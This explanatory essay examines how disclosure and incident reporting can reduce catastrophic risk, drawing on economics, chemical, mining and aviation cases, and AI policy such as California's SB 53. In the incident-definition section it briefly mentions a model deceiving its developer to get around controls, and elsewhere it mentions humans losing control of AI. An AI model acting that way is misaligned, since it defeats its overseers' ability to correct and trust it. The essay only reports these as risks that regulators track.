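# Transparency and disclosure as ways to reduce catastrophic technological risk

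## What counts as disclosure, and how could it prevent a disaster?

In the governance of dangerous technologies, transparency is how far outsiders can learn what an organisation or state knows and does about a danger. It matters because the people who run a chemical works, a nuclear reactor or an AI laboratory usually know more than anyone else about what could go wrong there. Governments have long tried to make some of that knowledge available to outsiders. A 1986 US law requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release, NASA collects aviation workers' accounts of close calls, and California and the European Union now require some AI developers to report serious incidents.

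AI developers still know much more about their models than outsiders do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Companies keep much of this information private.

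But disclosure can prevent a disaster only if somebody acts on the information, so its success depends largely on who receives it.

### Transparency, disclosure, honesty and verification

Disclosure means giving information about a danger to a specific audience, by choice or because a law requires it. Confidential reporting is disclosure to a regulator, an industry body or a group of peers, but not to the public. Honesty means saying nothing false or misleading. Verification means that someone other than the discloser checks whether a disclosure is true and complete.

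One of these does not automatically bring the others, though people often talk as if it did. A hypothetical plant keeps a toxic liquefied gas in a tank half a mile from a town. A relief valve on the tank, which should open before the pressure becomes dangerous, stuck twice last winter. Both times the pressure fell again and no gas escaped. Each was a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not.

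If the manager never lies but never volunteers information, the firm is honest, yet the town knows nothing about the valve. If the firm instead publishes a safety report that truthfully states "no releases this year", it has disclosed something, but the report is not honest because a reader will conclude that the tank is sound. When the law lets inspectors enter the site and read the maintenance log, outsiders can learn a good deal without any disclosure by the firm, even if the manager lies to everyone who asks.

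Verification is less independent than the rest, since a checker needs a disclosure to check. But it doesn't require the firm to be honest or the public to be informed. An inspector can test the valve, discover that the firm's confidential report was false, and keep the finding secret. An honest firm also has reason to want a checker, because if nobody tests its full description of the valve, outsiders cannot tell its report from that of a firm that left out the worst problems.

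### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

Disclosures differ in what a firm reveals, to whom, when, and who checks it. For example, a firm whose valve has failed twice could send the dates and pressures to the safety regulator within a week, and a state inspector could then check the report. Or the firm could include a paragraph about the valve in next year's annual report, which nobody checks.

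What to disclose often depends on how an "incident" is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use for AI. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This counts even if no one has been harmed, so the same event can be an incident under one law but not the other.

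A developer can disclose information to some audiences and not others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of how they train their models only with governments, because those details are commercially sensitive, but share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well as governments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that a company uses only internally. It sorts information about them into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each in public documents and in private reports to regulators. Disclosure carries risks because some true information can enable harm, which makes it an information hazard.

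Some audiences need information sooner than others. Valve designers can still use a lesson years later, but a warning may be useless to a fire brigade within hours. SB 53 reflects this difference by giving developers 15 days to report a critical incident, but 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Late disclosure can also leave outsiders unable to tell whether any safety work took place. According to Transformer's 2025 opinion piece *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information about the safety tests.

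In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains that AI companies check their own work, saying they "both do the homework and grade the homework".

### Five routes from disclosure to lower risk

The simplest way disclosure could prevent a disaster is by letting others learn from a failure. Engineers at another plant with the same valve read about the two failures and replace theirs. Operators of similar equipment are the ones who must act, so they need technical details such as the valve model, the temperature, and the cause. Pooled reports can help more than single ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that combined data on AI incidents can reveal hidden weaknesses that many systems share, so that companies can work together on better designs.

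The people who put pressure on a discloser don't need technical knowledge. Restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, reports early research in which revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. For this pressure to work, customers, investors, neighbours or regulators have to change what they do, and then the discloser has to notice and respond by becoming safer.

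Either step can go wrong. Fung and his co-authors give the example of shoppers who read the nutrition label on cookies and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes their behaviour without improving their heart health. Kolt and colleagues expect pressure to work on AI developers too, because outside experts who can check safety claims would give less careful companies a reason to spend more on safety, but nobody had tried such a scheme when they made this prediction.

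Disclosure can also warn the people who must respond to a disaster, such as firefighters, hospitals and public health agencies. A fire brigade that knows what a tank holds can plan an evacuation and buy the right masks. This doesn't make a leak less likely, but fewer people die if one happens. Transformer makes this case for AI, arguing that a company whose model can explain new pathways to biological weapons must tell biosecurity experts and officials immediately.

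Disclosure can also correct what rivals believe about each other. Suppose two competing plants both skip an expensive maintenance shutdown, each because it thinks the other is skipping it. If one can show that it does the work, the other can afford to do the same, though it must then choose to. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI development, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Disclosure helps in these cases only if the belief is false, because an honest disclosure from a rival that really is cutting corners would confirm the fear.

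Finally, disclosure can give lawmakers the evidence they need to write sensible rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Reports of actual failures ease the dilemma somewhat. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a reporting system can also reveal new sources of risk that regulators hadn't anticipated. Legislation often takes years, but it binds firms that would have ignored a competitor's bad experience or their neighbours' complaints.

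### Every route is a chain

Whichever route the information takes, someone has to notice the danger and report it, the recipient has to understand the report, and someone with the power to act has to do so.

Problems can be hard to notice, even in an industry that uses software to monitor other software. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the cases. Once someone notices a problem, reporting it depends on rules and on courage, because that person may also have caused it.

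People can know about a near miss and still misjudge what it means. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions*, a 2013 conference paper on process safety, cites research in which people treated a near miss as a modest success, lowered their estimate of the risk and behaved less carefully afterwards. If a valve sticks twice without causing an accident, for example, they may conclude that the tank can withstand it. After an explosion, the same two events look like obvious warnings. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists many disasters preceded by missed signals, including the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, but cautions that hindsight makes such signals seem clearer than they were.

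Finally, recipients can act on a disclosure only if they know what to do. In 2002 the US government introduced colour-coded levels of terrorist threat. According to Fung and colleagues, when officials raised the level, millions of Americans were unsure how to protect themselves. Regulators can also be unable to act on what they are told. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives reports on AI to have secure systems, technical competence, legal authority with the resources to use it, and independence.

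Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let each of the four links hold 80 percent of the time, given that the links before it have held. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 percent. Four fairly good links make a chain that fails more often than it works. Now mend one of them completely, say with a reporting law that every firm always obeys. The chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 51 percent. Perfect reporting has bought ten percentage points, and nearly half of all dangers still go uncorrected.

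Improving the weakest link in the chain helps most. If firms report only 20 percent of what they notice and each of the other links works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 10 percent of the time. Raising reporting to 80 percent would quadruple that rate, while making any one of the other links perfect would raise it only to about 13 percent.

The chain may have more than four links. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, divides the handling of near misses into seven stages. If each stage independently had an 80 percent chance of success, all seven would succeed about 21 percent of the time.

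Having several routes can partly make up for the weakness of one. If the neighbouring plant ignores the report, the fire brigade may still read it. But all the routes depend on the same early steps, such as someone noticing that the valve is sticking. If staff notice 80 percent of dangers, disclosure can help with at most 80 percent, however many audiences it reaches.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

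An incident report is an account of an accident or near miss that someone sends to a body able to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such reports from looser exchanges between companies and from the emergency work that follows an accident. Discussions of AI often confuse the three. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

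In the Forum's scheme, information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, so that all of them can learn before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, when a specific event meets set criteria. A law usually requires it, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, and is done mostly by the company's own staff. At the invented plant, engineers who swap notes on valves with other firms every month are sharing information. The letter to the regulator after a valve sticks is an incident report, and closing the feed pipe while the gas is escaping is incident response.

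Confusing them causes problems. The Forum argues that companies will say less to their peers if a remark to a peer can trigger a legal duty to report. If companies must report the cause before investigators know it, the early reports will be unreliable. And legally requiring companies to send reports does not give the recipient the staff to deal with them, so the last link in the chain stays weak.

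The Forum also wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. This preference is unsurprising, since its members would have to do the reporting, but it also reflects a real trade-off. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a low reporting threshold can swamp a system with false alarms, while a high or very exact one can miss serious events that nobody foresaw. It adds that defining the warning signs exactly may be impossible for a new technology. Because AI is a new technology, this is a reason not to rely on a short fixed list. The Academy suggests that even a strict system should leave a way to report unexpected severe events.

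### Why rare disasters are different

Most evidence that disclosure works comes from common harms, such as illness from unsanitary kitchens. Catastrophic risk, the chance of rare, very large-scale harm, is a harder case.

Nobody can learn the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened just by counting past accidents. Suppose 100 chemical plants run for ten years without a major explosion, a total of 1,000 plant-years. Even if the true rate were one explosion in 330 plant-years, or about one every three years across these plants, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of a decade without any. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved a more general limit on estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. No method can reliably estimate it to within a given relative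 error without assumptions about the structure of the process that produces the outcomes.

How a gas tank could fail depends on engineering details such as how the valve sticks, how the pressure then changes, and which alarm fails at the same time. Insiders know these details, and outsiders mostly don't. A frank account of how a machine fails can therefore be more useful than an accident-free record.

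The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) observes that the fewer accidents airlines have, the less they can learn from accidents. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how organisations cope when "history is not generous with experience". One way to get more evidence is to study near misses, which are far more common than accidents. People are also poor at learning from the few disasters that do happen. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, in *Organization Science*, they tend to attribute a rare event to peculiar circumstances and fall back on what they already believed.

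Large disasters also fall mostly on outsiders. A diner who sees a C in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, and the owner loses a sale that evening. A family living downwind of a gas tank can't respond this way because it doesn't buy the gas. It can complain, vote or sue, but these all take longer. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure in AI because many of the possible harms fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to pay for preventing them. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, however many people its tank kills.

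The company responsible may also not survive to learn from the accident. A restaurant that poisons a customer can clean its kitchen and reopen, but after the tank bursts, there may be no plant or company left to apply the lesson. Other operators would have to learn it from someone else, and in a bad enough pandemic, or if people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might not be able to learn either. Disclosure is therefore useful before the accident, when the danger is still a valve that sometimes sticks, though the firm could then lose business by reporting it.

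## Will companies reveal dangers unless forced, and does forcing them help?

In 1981 two American economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, published arguments that firms will disclose problems even when no law requires it. A chemical firm that reports a sticking valve may lose customers. But if buyers treat silence as bad news, a firm with a mediocre product does better to admit it than to say nothing. A government that bans lying would then gain nothing by also requiring disclosure.

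### Why silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with a single seller of boxes that could each hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may withhold information but not lie. A sensible buyer who sees the label "at least six apples" concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and labels every box with the full number.

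Suppose many firms sell a product, each knows its own product's safety score, and the scores range evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A firm with a score of 80 could charge 30 more by publishing its score, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. Buyers who realise that the silent firms all score between 0 and 50 will pay them only 25, which gives the firms between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The price a silent firm can charge keeps halving and is below 1 after six rounds, until only a firm with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

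Economists call this unravelling. Nobody has to live through the rounds, since a manager who can think them through will publish at once.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses which facts to show the person making it. The persuader could be a salesman facing a customer, or a firm facing its regulator. If showing facts costs nothing and the decision maker can tell when something is missing, the decision maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any missing fact is very unfavourable. For example, a safety inspector would count a missing test result as a failed test. The persuader's best reply is to show everything.

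The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap and buyers can check what the firm tells them. Buyers must also know that the firm has the information, notice its silence, and be able to pay less or refuse to buy.

### Where the argument breaks down

In practice, firms often don't disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from health care, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often fails to happen. For example, the economist Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, all low-fat salad dressings carried a label and most high-fat ones did not. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some shoppers evidently hadn't taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

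Safety is also harder to check than the number of apples in a box. Grossman notes that anyone with a scale can confirm a diamond's weight, but nobody can confirm a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. He proposes warranties for qualities that buyers can't check. A car maker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, which a maker of bad cars couldn't afford to do. A chemical company's promise to compensate a whole town after an explosion is worth much less, because the explosion may also bankrupt the company.

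Costs break the argument in a more interesting way. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the story in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the mathematics. The cost could be the expense of producing and checking the information, or the damage when competitors make use of it. Suppose it is 10 in the market above, and let T be the score at which a firm doesn't care whether it publishes or not. If it publishes, it keeps T − 10. If it stays silent, buyers lump it in with all the firms below T, whose average score is T/2, and pay it that. So

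T − 10 = T/2

which gives T = 20. Every firm below 20 stays silent. The threshold is always twice the cost, so a cost of 30 silences everyone below 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes at all.

The firms that stay silent are the ones that people worried about disasters most need to hear from. Buyers can still work out that a silent firm scores below 20, but they can't tell a firm at 19 from a firm at 2. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's in which firms withhold more when their information is less precise, because hiding an imprecise figure does them less harm. Estimates of the risk of a rare disaster are usually very imprecise.

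Even free disclosure can leave firms silent if buyers aren't sure that the firm knows its own score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sit on information that competitors couldn't use. In the version of Dye's model that Smith presents, some managers simply have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one of them. If a fraction p of firms don't know their scores, informed firms stay silent below a threshold T that solves

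50 − T = ((1 − p)/p) × T²/200

and for evenly distributed scores the solution is T = 100√p/(1 + √p). Because of the square root, a little ignorance in the market provides a lot of cover.

| Firms that don't know their own score | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of silent firms hiding a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 24 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 41 | 29% |

When only one firm in a hundred is ignorant, nine in ten silent firms are hiding something, but buyers can't safely accuse any particular one. Ignorance is a more believable excuse in some industries than in others. A plant manager can hardly claim not to know whether a valve stuck last winter, but the developer of a new technology may not know what it can do. That makes it easier for a developer that does know to stay silent.

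The remaining premise is that the audience treats silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number and decided whether to show it to a second player, who then had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Showing the number was free, lying was impossible, and the second player knew that the first had seen the number. Theory predicts nearly full disclosure under these conditions, but players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many of those who saw nothing guessed too high. The players who hid their numbers expected these high guesses, and their expectations were accurate on average.

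The guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their mistakes, and people rarely get feedback on catastrophic risks. Someone who eats out every week has many chances to learn which kinds of restaurant don't display their grade, but someone who lives beside a gas tank may wait thirty years for a single piece of feedback.

Firms do sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith points out that managers issue gloomy earnings forecasts more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued by investors for disclosing bad news late. Both motives depend on the bad news coming out eventually, as poor earnings always do, usually within a few months. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year will probably not come out while the present managers are in their jobs.

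### Firms that would rather not know

A firm can only disclose the dangers it has found, so forcing firms to disclose may make them less keen to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out when this happens.

To see the mechanism in the imaginary market, suppose half the firms can test their product at a cost of 10, while testing is far too expensive for the other half. If disclosure is voluntary, half the firms never learn their product's score, and the last row of the table applies. An untested firm sells at about 41. A firm that tests publishes any score above 41, hides any score below it, and sells at about 59 on average. Testing is worth the cost of 10 because it raises the average price by about 17.

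Now suppose a law makes every firm publish any test result it has. Buyers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested its product, so they pay it 50. A tested firm is paid its true score, which also averages 50 across all possible results. Testing would cost the firm 10 and on average earn it nothing extra, so it doesn't test. Buyers therefore learn none of the products' true scores, compared with about 29 percent of them under the voluntary system.

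The effect is less drastic in Polinsky and Shavell's own model. A firm that knows its risk can choose a better price, so testing has some value even when the firm must publish the result. That value is lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Whether mandatory disclosure makes society better off depends on how much good news is lost when firms skip tests and how much bad news is revealed by the tests they still run. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society, but they could not find a simple rule for when each is.

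In their model, voluntary disclosure helps only by producing extra good news, which lets customers buy safe products with more confidence. That doesn't help the family downwind of the tank, who need the bad news. But the model also omits something that would help them, because in it a firm decides how carefully to make its product before learning how dangerous the product is. A real firm can secretly test its valves and replace the bad ones, making the town safer without telling anyone. A disclosure law that stops the firm from testing would lose that benefit too.

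The case for mandatory disclosure is stronger when firms also have a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should clearly also make firms publish the results, since firms could no longer avoid bad results by not testing. US drug law comes fairly close to this. Companies must run trials before they can sell a drug and must report serious, unexpected harms that emerge during those trials. The state also has tools that customers lack. Although a private auditor cannot certify that a firm knows nothing, a court can demand the firm's documents and question its staff under oath.

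Regulators can only order tests they have thought of. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle makers in the United States, who must test that their brakes will stop a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not measure how toxic the smoke is. Bicycles and mattresses are old products that fail in familiar ways, but a new technology may fail dangerously in a way no regulator has listed. A firm that must publish everything it finds, but need only run the required tests, has little reason to look further. The same would apply to an AI developer that had to publish every dangerous ability it discovered but could decide how hard to search.

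Making firms pay for the harm they cause is another way to get them to test. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm from its product, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then stop caring about the risk because they know they will be compensated, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm wants to know the risk because it will pay for the harm. If the law makes only careless firms pay, the original problem returns, because in the model every firm takes just enough care to avoid paying. Strict liability also fails for the largest accidents, because a firm has no financial reason to investigate harm it will never pay for. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that harm from a nuclear accident or an out-of-control AI system could exceed what a whole industry can pay, and that US law caps what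 the nuclear industry owes after an accident.

### What happened when governments forced disclosure

Lawmakers tend to require disclosure after something terrible has happened. Dranove and Jin trace the 1906 US law on food and drug labels to exposés of the meat-packing and patent-medicine trades, including Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, and the 1962 drug law to the babies harmed by thalidomide. They also cite the political explanation that it usually takes a scandal to pass a disclosure law because its benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, while its costs fall on a few companies that will fight it.

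In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A smaller leak at the same company's plant in West Virginia followed within a year. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Toxics Release Inventory, which required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released. The government published the figures for every site. The political scientist James Hamilton found that companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later showed that the companies whose shares fell furthest then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Over about a decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half.

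That famous fall is weak evidence that forced disclosure helps. All large factories in the covered industries had to start reporting at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and nobody had collected the same figures before the law. Congress also tightened the air pollution rules in 1990. The factories estimated their own releases, so some of the reported fall may not have been real.

A more basic problem for preventing disasters is that the Inventory mostly covers routine pollution, the chemicals that leave a site through its chimneys, pipes and waste trucks. The Bhopal plant could have reported modest releases in an ordinary year while its storage tank became steadily more dangerous. Another part of the same 1986 law addresses the risk of disasters more directly by requiring companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store.

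Drinking water rules allow a better comparison. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, but only the larger ones had to mail it to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations at the larger ones by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Customers of a water company can't switch to another one, so any pressure must have come through complaints and local politics, or from managers who disliked having to mail out bad news.

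Large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways and might have improved faster anyway. The suppliers also collect their own samples, which raises the testing problem in another form. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples when doing so would dilute a bad result and keep them within the legal limit for bacteria. Some of the fall in violations may therefore be due to this extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

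After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required companies listed on the stock market to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. This offers an unusually clean test of forced disclosure, because the same records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared coal and metal mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. At the listed companies' mines, citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies were spending time on safety and not just recording fewer injuries.

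The share-price reactions that Christensen and colleagues measured suggest that many investors had not already read the website. In Grossman's model, rational investors would have read it, so this law would have had no effect. The main doubt about the study is whether listed companies would have improved anyway after Upper Big Branch, because managers of a company with famous shareholders may feel more exposed after a disaster than those of a family firm.

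The most convincing of these studies concerns press releases. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing them about inspections that ended in a fine above a certain level, around $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so which of them got a press release was close to random. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares later violations at other workplaces near the two groups. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as a single press release.

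Johnson's evidence suggests that the pressure came from workers. Employers seem to have feared that their staff would organise, complain or leave. The regulator also based the press releases on its own inspections, so no firm could avoid one by testing less. However, the study measures compliance and injuries near workplaces named in press releases, and it can't show whether the effect would last if the releases became so common that newspapers stopped printing them.

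Restaurant grades used to be the best-known success of disclosure. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared Los Angeles County, where restaurants began to display grades in 1998, with the rest of California. It found that inspection scores improved and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. For years, scholars and officials cited that figure as proof that a simple label could save lives.

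*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho et al., 2019) re-examined the evidence that Los Angeles County's restaurant grades prevented illness, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and was going to fall whatever the county did. When Ho and colleagues ran the same comparison on other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent effect. The grades may still have changed where people ate and how owners cleaned their kitchens, but there is no longer evidence that they prevented illness. It took sixteen years to find this out, even though food poisoning sends people to hospital every week and many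 economists had studied the policy.

### The case against compulsory disclosure, and the reply

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that better design cannot fix these laws, because they require too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, firms have to present it clearly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it to make an unfamiliar decision. Most people don't want to do this. They already receive far more disclosures than they could ever read, and every new one competes with the rest for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody, so a disclosure law can take the place of one that would have protected people directly.

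Another objection is that disclosure can make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had looked more closely. Advisers who were paid when people guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid when people guessed high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who hadn't been told.

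The advisers may have felt that, after a fair warning, exaggeration was no longer their fault. They may also have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. Either could happen with safety. A company that has published a frank list of its product's dangers might feel free to take more risks, since it has warned the public. But this was a laboratory game with small sums and a conflict of interest the advisers could not remove. A mine owner who has to publish an injury rate can lower it by making the mine safer, and Christensen and colleagues found that mine owners did.

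Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections also apply better to consent forms, mortgage papers and terms and conditions than to the disclosures in Johnson's study. Employers in that study did not have to read a form. They learned of a fine from the local press or their staff, and fixed their own workplaces.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil give the best answer to the critics, though their study of eighteen disclosure policies came out before the critics' book. They agree that many disclosure laws fail, and ask what distinguishes those that work. They argue that a disclosure works when it becomes part of what people already do. Users need to get information that matters to them when they are making a choice, in a form they can take in quickly. The firm then has to be able to see that users are reacting, and have a reason to care. A grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions for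 someone choosing where to eat, but a long safety manual in a government reading room does not.

The restaurant grades were among their leading examples, so Ho and colleagues' re-analysis weakens their reply. But the mine study, which came ten years later, fits their account very well. The only change was where the safety record appeared, and investors already read financial reports as part of their job. Disclosure can also help people who never read it. Dranove and Jin give the example of car rollovers. A US law of 2000 led to published rollover ratings for new cars, and these helped lead to minimum safety standards under a 2005 law, which made cars safer even for drivers who had never looked at a rating.

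### From common accidents to rare disasters

The better studies all measured frequent events, such as violations, injuries and hospital visits, because the effect of a disclosure law on rare disasters is almost impossible to measure directly. The 100 chemical plants discussed earlier together have about one major explosion every three years. If a law halved that rate, a researcher would need about 140 years of records before the law, covering about 46 explosions, and another 140 years after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. The case for disclosure as a protection against catastrophe therefore depends on evidence about smaller harms, and on the assumption that what reduces them also reduces large ones.

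Sometimes it is reasonable to infer a lower risk of disaster from a drop in measured harm, because the two share a cause. If inspectors cite a mine for bad ventilation, and bad ventilation lets explosive gas build up, then a company that cuts its citations is also less likely to have an explosion.

Disclosed safety figures don't always reflect the risk of a catastrophe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Boots and handrails help prevent falls and cuts, but preventing explosions requires sound equipment, working alarms and enough trained operators. An investor who compared two refineries by their injury rates might therefore have preferred the more dangerous one.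 Public pressure over those rates could also push a company to spend its safety budget on preventing minor injuries instead of explosions.

Catastrophic risks also differ in who can apply the pressure. OSHA's press releases worked because workers knew about the danger, had a personal stake in it, and could confront their employer right away. A catastrophe would mostly kill outsiders, many of whom don't know beforehand that they are at risk. Regulators and insurers can act for them, but whether disclosure works then depends on a few experts with the power to intervene, and mailing a report to every household adds little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's concern that disclosures confuse laypeople matters less when the readers are experts. Firms that prefer not to test are a bigger problem here, because only their own engineers can find many of these dangers.

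Pressure also affects what people are willing to write down. It does the least damage when outsiders can measure a hazard without the firm's help, as OSHA inspectors can when they count missing guard rails. But nobody outside the plant will know that a valve stuck overnight unless the operator reports it, and an operator who expects the report to appear in the newspaper has a good reason not to log the fault.

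## How does sharing near misses prevent accidents?

In the early 1970s, many American pilots kept quiet about their mistakes because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, could fine them or suspend their licences for mistakes they admitted. A crash near Washington in 1974 led the government to try another approach.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds at Washington National Airport forced Trans World Airlines Flight 514 to divert to Dulles in cloud and rain. When the plane was 44 miles away, a controller told the crew they were "cleared" for the approach. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) found that the captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The controller expected the crew to follow their chart, which kept aircraft higher until they had passed Round Hill.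 The captain noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with the crew and decided it didn't apply to them. The plane hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too soon and landed safely. They realised their mistake only when they looked at the chart again on the ground. Their airline, which NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies as United, had just started a programme that let pilots report such incidents anonymously and promised not to punish them, so they reported it. United warned all its own crews, but no system existed for passing the warning on to TWA's crews.

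The FAA had received several warnings before Flight 514 crashed, although people usually tell this as a story about pilots who never got one. United had contacted the control tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would give this clearance closer to the airport and watch the planes on radar when they had time. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970, warning that unclear clearances could lead to disaster. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. Sharing United's report with other pilots might have saved Flight 514, but so might a regulator that acted on the warnings it received.

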